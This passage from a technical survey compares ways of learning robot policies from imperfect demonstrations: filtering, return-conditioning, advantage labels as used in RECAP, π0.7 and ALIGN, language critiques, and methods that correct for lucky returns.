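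The second change deals with targets beyond the data. For recordings in the top 5%, training adds random noise to the return, enough to lift it to the log's maximum or above, and penalizes the network if its actions then differ from the logged ones:

$$\big( a_t - \pi(s_t, \omega_t^{\text{raised}}) \big)^2$$

The network learns to respond to an impossible request by doing what the best demonstrators did.

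The table compares CWBC, plain RvS, and filtered BC on the top 10%. CWBC and RvS both use the expert's return as the target. Each row averages results over three simulated robots.

| Log | Filtered BC | RvS | RvS with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| From the start of training | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| Half-trained and expert | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 |
| Average | 74.0 | 64.6 | 76.5 |

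Most of the gain over RvS comes from the penalty, which raised the average to 73.1 by itself, while reweighting alone lowered it to 61.7. The gain over filtered BC is small and comes almost entirely from the logs that start at the beginning of training. Those logs contain recordings of every quality, which human logs seldom do, and even their top tenth is mixed.

The pattern reverses when the return is a success flag. On six maze tasks, the penalty had no effect on average, as expected when the target is always 1 and the data include successes. Reweighting raised the average success rate from about 18% to 29%.

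### Stitching

A log might contain demonstrations from two operators. The first starts at a tray and carries the key to the hook about half the time and somewhere useless otherwise, but never manages to hang it. The second starts at the hook with the key in the gripper and always hangs it. Together, the recordings contain everything a robot needs to get a key from the tray onto the hook, but no single recording shows the key being both carried from the tray and hung.

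Return-conditioning can't solve this example, adapted from one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, even with unlimited data. Every recording from the tray has a return of 0, so no training example there has a target of 1. With a target of 0, the robot goes to the hook half the time, then fumbles like the first operator because its target is still 0. A dynamic programming method would learn from the second operator that being at the hook is valuable, and from the first how to get there.

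A network might in principle generalize from one situation to the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated dot moving around a plane. Some recordings led from the left of the plane to the goal, and others started elsewhere and crossed that path without turning onto it. RvS did almost as well as dynamic programming methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. Decision Transformer conditions on the history, and no recording with that history had turned toward the goal. The team then added recordings that led from the same start in a useless direction, and RvS failed too. In the first test, it had apparently just followed the most common behavior until it reached a place where the target return helped.

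This result matters for human logs because a memory of earlier steps is very useful for cloning people, but it can also tie the policy to whole recordings.

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the third condition of the theorem. A consistent target commits the policy to a return that some recording achieved from the start. Their method, reinforced RCSL, drops the condition and works as follows:

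1. Train a return-conditioned policy as usual.
2. Train a second network to predict, for each situation, the highest return-to-go that the log contains from there.
3. At every step, use that prediction as the target.

They prove that, in a deterministic task, this does at least as well as any consistent target. In the tray example, the target switches from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches the hook, so the robot hangs the key. But the target is still 0 at the tray, and the robot goes from there to the hook only half the time.

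To fix that, Liu and colleagues relabel the log. Working backward through each recording, they replace the return-to-go $g_t$ with

$$\max\left\{ r_t + f^*(s_{t+1}), \; r_t + g_{t+1} \right\}$$

where $f^*$ is the best return-to-go found so far from the next situation and $g_{t+1}$ is the new label of the next step. Carrying the key to the hook now gets the label 1, and the robot does it every time. In a deterministic task, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions from the log. This is very close to dynamic programming, although each pass starts from returns that are already in the data.

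Liu and colleagues train the second network to predict a high quantile of the return, such as the 99th percentile, because predicting the average isn't enough. The right quantile depends on how rare good recordings are. In a simple maze, the 95th percentile worked and the 85th did not when 10% of recordings reached the goal, but when 1% did, the 99th worked and the 90th did not. Expectile regression, an alternative based on squared errors, can produce targets that never occurred in the log.

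On nine logs of simulated robots, the single-step version with quantiles raised the average score of RvS from 58.2 (with the best fixed target) to 66.9, and that of Decision Transformer from 74.7 to 76.4. The evidence for stitching in harder tasks is limited. In two medium-sized mazes with a four-legged robot, RvS still scored below 1 and Decision Transformer below 4. Adding a learned value function raised the score to about 50 in the one maze where the team reported it. Emmons and colleagues found that filtered BC scored about 40 on mazes of this size, so this simpler method may be a better first choice. The quantile method also treats a lucky return as repeatable. In the key log, the best return from the start is 1 whatever the operator does, and the mistake rate stays at 27%.

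### Results on benchmarks and human data

In theory, return-conditioning and filtered BC have much the same limits. Both need good returns to be reasonably common from every starting state. If filtering keeps a fraction $\rho$ of $N$ recordings, it learns from $\rho N$ examples, while conditioning learns from all $N$ but has more to learn. Dynamic programming doesn't need return coverage or a deterministic task, but it does need a log that covers the best policy's actions and a network that can represent the values at every stage of the calculation, which is harder to check. Dynamic programming methods are also unstable in practice.

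Brandfonbrener and colleagues varied the return coverage in another test with the moving dot. The log held 100 random walks that drifted past a goal in the center, and they applied three different reward functions to the same kind of movements. When the reward grew gradually toward the goal, RvS and Decision Transformer did well, though not as well as IQL, which learns values. With a reward only at the goal, they performed poorly. In the third version, a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, so almost every walk that reached it lost more points than it gained, and neither method achieved a positive return. Whether the policy could learn from the log therefore depended on the reward function.

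In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found a setting where conditioning has the advantage. They took logs of simulated robots with a reward at every step and moved all the reward to the end of each recording. Decision Transformer's score barely changed (77.5 before, 76.6 after), while that of CQL, a dynamic programming method, fell from 83.6 to 40.8. CQL has to pass a late reward back through many steps, whereas the return-to-go label includes it at every step from the start. Many robot logs have only a success flag at the end, so this is the more realistic case. Decision Transformer also never got worse when they added poorer recordings to the log, while plain cloning did best with the top 20% to 40% of recordings and got worse as more were added.

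Those logs come from software agents. Return-conditioning's best result on logs from people is on a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only 25 human recordings, which were good but not optimal, with a reward at every step. There was room to improve on cloning, and return-conditioning beat the dynamic programming method TD3+BC, which was very unstable on so little data. IQL did about as well as RvS, and Decision Transformer did best. Dynamic programming performed better on a log of 5,000 expert recordings of the same task.

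This suggests that return-conditioning suits small sets of competent demonstrations with a detailed score. But the evidence comes from one task with three training runs, and the team tried several settings for each method and reported the best. The team suggests that Decision Transformer's lead may also come from its memory.

The human kitchen demonstrations gave the opposite result. RvS conditioned on reward scored 1.0 on average over the three logs, compared with 51.5 for plain cloning. The target was 110 on a scale where an expert scores 100, so the policy may have failed because the target was outside the range of the data. Emmons and colleagues also tried conditioning the network on a goal, which specifies what to achieve rather than only how much. With the object positions after all the chores were done as the goal, it scored 54.0.

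Bhargava and colleagues recommend Decision Transformer or cloning over CQL for human demonstrations, based partly on recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues collected. Every attempt in those recordings succeeds, so the return-to-go is 1 at every step, and a policy conditioned on it is just a clone with a constant extra input. To separate clean demonstrations from clumsy ones, an engineer would need another return, such as completion time, and a target that the log can support.

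## Conditioning on step-by-step quality labels

Return-to-go labels give a low score to good steps that come before a mistake. Labeling each step's quality separately avoids this. When an operator carries the key to the hook, drops it and picks it up again, the carrying and picking up can count as good and the drop as bad. In advantage conditioning, the policy receives such a label as an extra input during training, and the user sets it to "good" when the policy runs.

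### Labeling a bad step instead of deleting it

With unlimited data, the same Bayes formula applies as for filtering and return-conditioning. Conditioning on "good" multiplies each action's frequency by its rate of "good" labels divided by the average rate. Deleting every step labeled bad and cloning the rest gives the same policy. In the invented key log, if the labels follow the true average advantages, every push is labeled bad and both methods always align.

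As with return-conditioning, the two methods can differ when data is limited. The network can learn more by training on the bad steps, such as what a dropped key looks like, but it also has to learn the bad actions. If it learns to ignore the label, it copies the mistakes, as in ordinary cloning.

Training one network on both good and bad actions can hurt performance. *Failing Forward* (2026) compares a single action generator, which has the word "success" or "failure" added before the task description, to a pair of separate generators, one for successful recordings and one for failed ones. The single generator stacked a simulated cube in 72.0% of trials, against 84.7% for the pair, and stood a peg upright in 75.3%, against 90.7%. Other wordings of the label caused a similar drop. The suggested reason is that training on failed actions changes the weights that also produce successful ones.

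### Strengthening the label at run time

Training on both kinds of step has another use. If the label is missing from some of the training examples, the same network also learns the plain behavior policy. The difference between its predictions with and without the label shows what "good" changes, and the user can exaggerate that difference. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation, where it makes pictures match their captions more closely. For a policy, the result is

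$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\mu(a \mid s)} \right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\beta = 0$ gives plain cloning, $\beta = 1$ gives the labeled policy, and larger values exaggerate the label's effect. (This $\beta$ works in the opposite direction to the temperature in AWR.)

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, showed that such a policy improves on the behavior policy, and that the user can choose the size of the step at run time without training again. The core of the argument is short. Call the ratio in brackets $f$, and suppose that actions with a higher advantage are more likely to have the label "good", so that $f$ rises with $A$. Advantages average to zero under $\mu$, so the average advantage of the new policy's actions is

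$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^\beta A]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^\beta]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_\mu(f^\beta, A)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^\beta]} \ge 0$$

because a quantity that rises with $A$ can't have a negative covariance with it. A policy whose actions have a non-negative average advantage in every situation does at least as well as the behavior policy.

Guidance can even make up for poor labels. Suppose the key log is labeled only with success flags, so the 20 lucky pushes count as good.

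| $\beta$ | Pushes straight in | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 79% |
| 2 | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 3% | 89% |

Guidance can get below 27%, the limit for AWR with the same information, because the network averages over outcomes before guidance sharpens the result. Setting $\beta$ to 2 has the same effect as collecting new attempts with the filtered policy and filtering those too. However, guidance also amplifies errors in the labels. If a rare mistake happened to succeed both times it occurred, a higher $\beta$ would make it more common.

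### How RECAP labels each step

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used advantage conditioning to train a large vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. They work at the company Physical Intelligence and call their method RECAP. It runs as follows:

1. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
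2. Every step earns a reward of −1. A success adds nothing at the end, and a failure adds a large penalty. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took.
3. A value model learns to predict the return-to-go from the images and the instruction. In effect, it estimates how many steps remain until success.
4. The advantage of a step comes from the next 50 steps, or one second:

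$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(s_{t+50}) - V(s_t)$$

5. If the advantage is above a threshold, the step gets the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative".
6. The policy trains on all the data, with this text placed just before the actions. In 30% of examples, the text is missing.
7. At run time, the text is always "Advantage: positive", with guidance as an option.

The table applies the formula to an invented recording of 480 steps in which the operator drops the key. Each row covers 50 steps. The last column compares the predicted number of remaining steps with the number the operator took.

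| What happens | Predicted steps left, before and after | Advantage over 50 steps | Advantage over the rest of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the key toward the hook | 300, then 240 | +10 | −180 |
| Fumbles and drops it | 240, then 340 | −150 | −190 |
| Picks it up | 340, then 280 | +10 | −40 |
| Pauses | 280, then 280 | −50 | −50 |

The 50-step version picks out the drop and the pause and keeps the recovery. The version that uses the rest of the recording makes the carrying look almost as bad as the drop.

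RECAP uses both versions. Before the model learns any particular task, it trains on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, with labels computed from the rest of the recording. Amin and colleagues chose this version because it needs only one prediction per example, and they found that it works well with so much varied data. They use the more precise 50-step labels later, when the model trains on its own attempts at a task. Human demonstrations are therefore judged mostly by the less precise label.

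The threshold is usually well above the average. About 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive in the first stage, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, the team lowered the share to 10%. A strict threshold during training has much the same effect as guidance at run time. The team relied mainly on the threshold because strong guidance pushed movements to the edge of what the model had learned and made them too aggressive. When they did use guidance, they kept $\beta$ between 1.5 and 2.5.

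### What RECAP achieved

The resulting model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. On espresso and varied laundry, practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The success rate was at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

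On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided attempts raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. For building cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. The robot became slower after the first round, but its output doubled in the second.

Most of this improvement comes from removing the robot's mistakes. There is less evidence about human mistakes. Amin and colleagues report that fine-tuning worked better on a model trained on labeled demonstrations than on one trained without labels, but they give no figures. During that fine-tuning, they marked every demonstrated action as positive, which gave slightly better results than using the value model's labels. These demonstrations were hand-picked, so they probably contained fewer mistakes.

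The team also trained policies on the same laundry data with AWR and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of good actions through updates of limited size. Both did much worse than RECAP and hardly better than the policy they were meant to improve. The AWR policy succeeded reasonably often but was slow. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update, and with that limit it learned little.

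This comparison favors labeling over weighting, but it covers only one task. The AWR policy also started from a model trained without advantage labels, so the two policies differed in more than one respect. In the ALOE experiments, AWR did better than RECAP at assembling a phone kit, so the ranking doesn't always hold.

### The collar test

One experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centered and facing up, starting from a layout that often led the earlier policy to get the collar wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

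This was possible because the label counted a fold with the collar facing down as a failure, even if the fold was neat. The value model could then trace that failure to particular steps. Under a looser rule that accepted any neat fold, the same result would have counted as a success, and the value model would have had no basis for marking the moves that led to it.

It is less clear how much the robot learned from its own attempts alone. The main text describes the robot as learning without human interventions, but for this experiment the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections and about 1,000 unaided ones.

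### Marking every human correction as good

When a person takes over from the robot, RECAP marks all of that person's actions as positive, whatever the value model predicts. The original justification was that this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. In the later conference version, Amin and colleagues call it a deliberate choice, consistent with earlier methods that treat interventions as expert behavior. They also admit that operators can't guarantee the best action, that taking over is disruptive, and that the labeling may not be optimal.

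The rule is reasonable because a correction usually begins in an unusual situation, where the value model was trained on little data, and may start with a move that looks like a setback, such as backing away from the hook. The correction also only has to be better than what the robot was about to do.

But people also make mistakes during corrections. They have to work out what the robot was doing and get used to the controls in the middle of a movement, so the first second or two may be hesitant. RECAP gives these moments the same positive label that the policy is conditioned on at run time. If people controlled the robot for a tenth of the time and 40% of the robot's own steps counted as positive, corrections would make up 22% of the positive examples, so even a small share of human errors could have a noticeable effect.

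Corrections also make the mistakes before them look harmless, as they do with AWR, so a bad grasp may pass the threshold. The team uses corrections to fix large mistakes and relies on the robot's own practice to improve speed and fine detail. They collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot was already nearly as fast as the expert and it was hard to show it anything better. An engineer who wants to keep the rule could at least leave out the first second of each correction, or have a reviewer remove the clumsy ones.

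### Several labels at once: π0.7

The next model from Physical Intelligence takes more detailed labels and relies on people for most of them. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, added three to the text that the model receives:

- **Speed** is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
- **Quality** is a human rating of the whole recording from 1 to 5.
- **Mistake** is a yes-or-no label for a short segment, marked by hand, for errors such as a failed grasp or doing the wrong part of the task.

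Only the mistake label can separate an error from the recovery that follows it, because the other two labels apply to the whole recording, as the ratings in filtered BC do.

At run time, the user asks for quality 5, no mistake, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task. About one recording in seven was at least that fast, so the length request avoids the common problem in return-conditioning of asking for something rare in the data. The combination of all three requests could still be rare, although fast recordings tend to be good. The model also uses guidance on these labels. The published weights of 1.3 to 2.2 equal 2.3 to 3.2 on the scale used above, because the published formula applies them on top of a prediction that already uses the label.

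The labels let the team train on data that most projects would throw away, including failed demonstrations and earlier models' practice attempts. The single general model $\pi_{0.7}$ performed about as well as the separately trained RECAP models on the espresso, box and laundry tasks, and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. Versions trained without the labels, or without the robots' own attempts, did worse on all these tasks, mainly because they were slower.

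The team also ran the most direct comparison of filtering and labeling on human data. They graded operators' recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, and made four training sets from the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. They trained two models on each set, one with the labels and one without. Adding the lower-graded recordings could make the policy worse without labels, but with labels the policy kept improving as the set grew, even though the average quality of the data fell.

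The four models without labels are filtered BC with four different cutoffs, so the engineer has to find the right cutoff. With labels, apparently no cutoff is needed, and even the worst fifth of the recordings was useful. Bhargava and colleagues saw the same pattern with Decision Transformer on simulated robots.

However, the test covers one task, and the three labels were always present or absent together, so it can't separate the effect of marking individual mistakes from the effect of rating whole recordings. Both methods also needed people to grade the data. An engineer with good grades should probably try them as model inputs before using them to delete data, at least with a large model that has enough capacity to learn both good and bad folding. This may not apply to a small network trained on 100 recordings.

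### ALIGN: which labels, and where they enter the network

In ALIGN, Wang and colleagues worked at that smaller scale, using 100 standard demonstrations and 100 with deliberate retries for each of two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key. Each demonstration with retries contains one or two failed attempts followed by a recovery. Every demonstration ends in success, so a success flag would not distinguish between them.

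The labels come from a classifier trained on 400 other standard demonstrations. Given two frames from the same recording, it learns to output "good" if one comes more than 30 frames after the other. To label a new recording, it compares each frame with the one 50 frames earlier and outputs "good" if the task appears to have moved forward. The team compared these labels with two other kinds, both made by estimating a continuous score and then applying a threshold. One imitates RECAP, and the other imitates $\chi_0$, a system that estimates progress within each stage of a task.

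| Labels | Bowls: precision | Bowls: recall | Key: precision | Key: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP-style | 98.1% | 71.1% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| $\chi_0$-style | 97.8% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 75.6% |
| ALIGN | 97.7% | 79.2% | 90.7% | 89.1% |

Precision is the share of frames labeled good that annotators agreed were good, and recall is the share of good frames that were labeled good. Neither is a good measure of how well a method finds mistakes, because nearly all frames count as good. The annotators marked as bad only about 20 frames after the start of each retry and 30 after the start of each failure, which is a second or less of video. As with Robometer's F1, a labeler that gave every frame the same label could score very well. The share of bad frames that each method identified would be more informative.

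The effect on the robot was clearer. The table gives success rates over 30 trials, so differences of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance.

| Labels | How the label enters the network | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, standard demonstrations only | | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| None, with the retry-heavy ones | | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| $\chi_0$-style | Text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
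| ALIGN | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN | Extra input next to the text | 76.7% | 53.3% |
| ALIGN | Added at each layer of the action network | 83.3% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN | Rescales each layer of the action network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Without labels, doubling the number of demonstrations by adding the retry-heavy ones made almost no difference. With labels, the same recordings became useful.

ALIGN's comparison with RECAP is not quite fair, because its RECAP-style labels differ from RECAP's own. RECAP labels an action using the second after it, while ALIGN bases all its labels on the 50 frames before it. In ALIGN, the start of a fumble can therefore still count as good, and the start of the recovery can count as bad. The RECAP-style labels also mark the top 70% of frames as good, whereas RECAP marks 30% or 40%. RECAP's main text puts the threshold at the 30th percentile, which may explain the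 difference. ALIGN's own classifier marked only about 5% of the training frames as bad, so the RECAP-style labels must have marked many ordinary frames as bad.

The other half of the study is about how to stop the network from ignoring the label. A text label must pass through the language part of the model before it affects the movements. In the best version, the label instead sets how much each layer of the action network scales and shifts its signals. The model generates actions by refining random noise in small steps, so the label influences every step.

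To measure the influence directly, the team fixed the images, the noise and the refinement step, and changed only the label. For each label $c$ and test case $i$, $\delta_i^c$ is how far the predicted direction of refinement moves from the average over labels. The score is

$$\frac{B}{B + W}$$

where $B$ measures how far apart the average shifts for the different labels are, and $W$ measures how much the shift varies between test cases with the same label. Over six ways of feeding in the label, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with success on the bowls and 0.93 on the key.

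A high score doesn't necessarily mean the label is useful. A policy that always moved the arm a little lower when the label was "good" would get a perfect score, because the score is higher when the label shifts the movement in the same direction everywhere. A useful label should affect the movement at the hook and hardly at all on the way there.

Text may also be an unusually weak signal in small projects like this one. When the team trained one model on three tasks and named the task only in the text, it never unscrewed a bottle cap or hung a key. When the task was also fed into the action network, the model succeeded in 73.3% of bottle cap trials and 50.0% of key trials. RECAP's text labels worked, but they were included throughout its model's training on tens of thousands of hours of data.

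### Deleting and labeling with the same classifier

ALIGN includes a further test on opening a wardrobe door, which compares deletion and labeling with identical labels. Each method had 50 trials.

| Method | Success | Average time of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, standard demonstrations | 28% | 50.2 s |
| Cloning, with retries | 34% | 51.7 s |
| RECAP-style labels | 64% | 42.5 s |
| ALIGN's labels, bad frames deleted | 76% | 50.5 s |
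| ALIGN's labels, used as an input | 86% | 43.2 s |

Deleting 5.7% of the frames produced most of the improvement, raising success from 34% to 76%. Using the labels as an input added another 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and made the robot about seven seconds faster. RECAP-style labels used as an input in the same way did worse than deletion with ALIGN's labels. On this task, the choice of labels seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they were used for deletion or conditioning.

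Cloning only the standard demonstrations, which contain no deliberate retries, succeeded in 28% of trials, so it is odd that deletion helped so much. The classifier may also have removed pauses and small stumbles from the standard demonstrations, but the study did not test this.

ALIGN's classifier has to be trained anew for each task, and its training data includes no labeled mistakes. It learns only from steady progress, so it would probably mark a deliberate step backwards, such as putting a shoelace down for a better grip, as bad. A label with two values also can't rank a clumsy recovery below a clean movement. However, using three classes instead of two reduced success on the key task from 40.0% to 20.0% with text labels and from 56.7% to 33.3% with the best method. All these classes came from the same measure of elapsed frames, so the extra ones may have contained more noise.

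### Written critiques

A label can also describe what is wrong with an action. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, gave each recorded step a short description with three parts: how far the task has come, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. Hand-written rules generated these from quantities such as the distance to an object. The method then has two stages:

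1. A small language model learns to predict the description from the situation and the action, using good and bad demonstrations.
2. The policy clones only the expert demonstrations, with an added penalty when its own action makes the description of the expert's action less likely.

The bad demonstrations only teach the language model what a bad action looks like. Unlike in advantage conditioning, the policy never learns to produce those actions and needs no label at run time.

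The table lists success rates on two of the eight simulated tasks for simple policy networks and for versions that reduce the description to a number or to three categories.

| Feedback | Putting a lid on a box | Pushing two blocks to targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 34.4% |
| One number | 63.6% | 38.8% |
| Three categories | 82.0% | 40.4% |
| Written description | 80.4% | 47.2% |

On the lid task, labeling steps with three categories worked as well as labeling them with sentences, so most of the benefit there came from separating progress, quality and direction. Gains were smaller for diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining noise. Their scores on the same two tasks rose from 64.8% to 69.2% and from 83.6% to 88.0%.

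Yang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that someone knows which demonstrations are expert. Instead, they treated any run of consecutive steps as expert if all its descriptions were positive. On a sweeping task, when they used runs of two steps, only 23% of the selected steps came from experts. Plain cloning succeeded in 53.3% of trials and the critique method in 72.0%. Runs of ten steps raised the expert share to 84%, and plain cloning then did better than the critique method, with 94.7% success against 88.0%. On the lid task, critiques helped at both settings. When the labels are accurate enough to select nearly clean data, a more complicated method may add little.

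The main obstacle is writing accurate critiques without hand-made rules. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them for the lid task, its critiques matched the rules only 46.1% of the time on whether an action was good and 18.8% of the time on how to correct the movement. The resulting policy succeeded in 55.2% of trials, about the same as with randomly shuffled descriptions (55.6%) or none at all. A larger captioning model raised the success rate to 61.6%. Models newer than o4-mini should write better critiques, but even GPT-6.1 Sol misses most setbacks, and a model has to identify an error before it can suggest a correction.

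## When high returns came from luck or from information missing in the log

Filtering and return-conditioning multiply each action's frequency in the log by how often it led to the chosen outcome. They therefore favor actions with a good chance of a high return, even when other actions have a higher average return.

The two rankings agree when the log records a success flag, since the average of the flag is the chance of success, but they can disagree when it records a score. In a variant of the key log, the operator always gets the key onto the hook eventually, and the score is the time it took. Aligning first takes 10 seconds. Pushing straight in takes 4 seconds if the key catches and 30 if it falls, each half of the time, so it averages 17 seconds. As before, the operator aligns first 60 times and pushes straight in 40 times.

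| Recordings the engineer keeps | Cloned policy pushes straight in | Its average time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 12.8 s |
| Fastest 80% | 25% | 11.8 s |
| Fastest 50% | 40% | 12.8 s |
| Fastest 20% | 100% | 17.0 s |

The fastest fifth of the log contains only lucky pushes, so a policy cloned from it makes the mistake every time. Return-conditioning with a target of 4 seconds gives the same policy. One warning sign is an action, like pushing here, that is common in both the best and the worst recordings.

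### A sure reward and two gambles

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes an example in which no amount of data helps. An agent chooses at random among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 1 half of the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a bigger gamble with an average of −5.

Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. Among the recordings with that return, the share that took the smaller gamble is

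$$\frac{\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}$$

so the policy gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

$$\frac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \frac{2}{3} \times 1 = -0.17$$

although a sure 1 was available. The policy never learns from the losing gambles, because they have a different return. If the user asks for the prize that only the bigger gamble pays, the policy takes that gamble every time.

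*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) raises the same concern about self-driving cars. A turn across traffic may go well only if the oncoming driver slows down, and a policy conditioned on a high target return acts as if the driver will. Similarly, a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent was weak, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025). An earlier method conditions on the return against the worst-case opponent instead, but it estimates that return accurately only if the game has no chance events.

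A different target sometimes fixes the problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three one-step examples, in which $\varepsilon$ is a small probability:

- The only action pays 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise nothing. A policy with a target of 1 gets $\varepsilon$ on average. It misses its target, but nothing better was available.
- Demonstrators choose equally often between an action that always pays $1-\varepsilon$ and one that pays 1 with probability $\varepsilon$. With a target of 1, the policy always takes the risky action. Lowering the target to $1-\varepsilon$ makes it always take the safe one.
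- A good action pays 1 with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a bad one with probability $\varepsilon$, but demonstrators choose the good one only with probability $\varepsilon$.

In the last example, a target of 1 gives the good action a probability of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The only other return in the log is 0, and conditioning on 0 makes the policy worse, so no choice of target return can fix the problem. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the policy succeeds half the time, while always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

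That is still far better than the demonstrators, who succeed 18% of the time. They choose the bad action so often that its lucky successes are as numerous as the successes from the rare good action. Strengthening the label's effect helps here. Guidance with $\beta = 2$ would raise the good action's share from 50% to 90%.

### What a success flag guarantees

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that exact cloning of successful recordings never lowers the success rate, as long as the flag measures what the user wants and the recorded situation contains everything that matters. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the success rate after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_+$ the policy cloned from the successes. Then in every situation

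$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_+}[A(s,a)]}{V(s)} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2} = \chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \mu)$$

The first equality is the variance formula for filtering a single decision, written as a relative gain. The right side is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy differs from the old one.

The guarantee can be very weak. In Russo's example, two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and cloning the successes achieves only 1% of the possible gain. The engineer can use the second equality to check for this without new attempts. If the clone of the successes hardly differs from the clone of the whole log, filtering has achieved almost nothing.

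Russo extends the guarantee to scores by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and counting each recording as a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. Weighting each recording by its rescaled score should have the same effect with less noise. In the timed key log, this gives a lucky push a weight of 1, an unlucky push 0 and an alignment 0.77. With these weights, the clone's rate of pushing straight in falls from 40% to 30%.

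Keeping the fastest 80% did better, at 25%, and Russo explains how a cutoff can both help and hurt. In a test with 100 actions, one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to give rewards close to 0 or close to 1. With a cutoff of 0.8, the reliable action passes 92% of the time and a typical other action about 30%, so the cutoff separates them more sharply than their averages do. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 lets the reliable action pass only 1.5% of the time and a typical other action 6%, so the policy moves toward the other actions and gets worse.

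### Grouping recordings so that luck averages out

Paster and colleagues replace the return with a quantity that luck can't change. They group the recordings so that a recording's group gives no information about how chance events turned out, then label each recording with its group's average return. In the gambling example, the groups are the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1, so a target of 1 matches only the sure reward. In the original key log, the groups would be aligning, with an average of 0.90, and pushing, with an average of 0.50, so a policy with a target of 0.90 would align every time.

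Their theorem states when a policy can reliably reproduce a group's behavior. Let $I(\tau)$ be the group of recording $\tau$, and $h_t$ the history up to and including situation $s_t$. The policy for group $z$ reliably produces behavior that belongs to group $z$ if and only if, at every step,

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, I(\tau) = z) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

A trajectory's probability is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The policy copies the action probabilities from its group of recordings, but the transition probabilities come from the world. The policy's results therefore match the group's only if chance events in the group happened at their natural rates. They usually don't in groups of recordings with the same return. For example, the gamble always wins in the recordings with a return of 1.

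An early version of the theorem was wrong because it allowed a policy without memory. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample in which a policy chooses 0 or 1 twice, with no randomness in the environment. The sequences 00 and 11 form one group, and 01 and 10 form another. A policy that imitates the first group without remembering its first choice picks 0 or 1 at random both times, so half of its attempts fall in the second group. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory of the whole history, though they report that policies without memory work well in practice.

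Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. One network assigns each recording to a group. It trains to make the group useful to a second network that predicts the actions, and useless to a third that predicts the next situation.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The loss for the first network is

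$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, I(\tau))$$

where the two constants set the balance. Without the first term, the network could put every recording in the same group, which would contain no information about luck or anything else.

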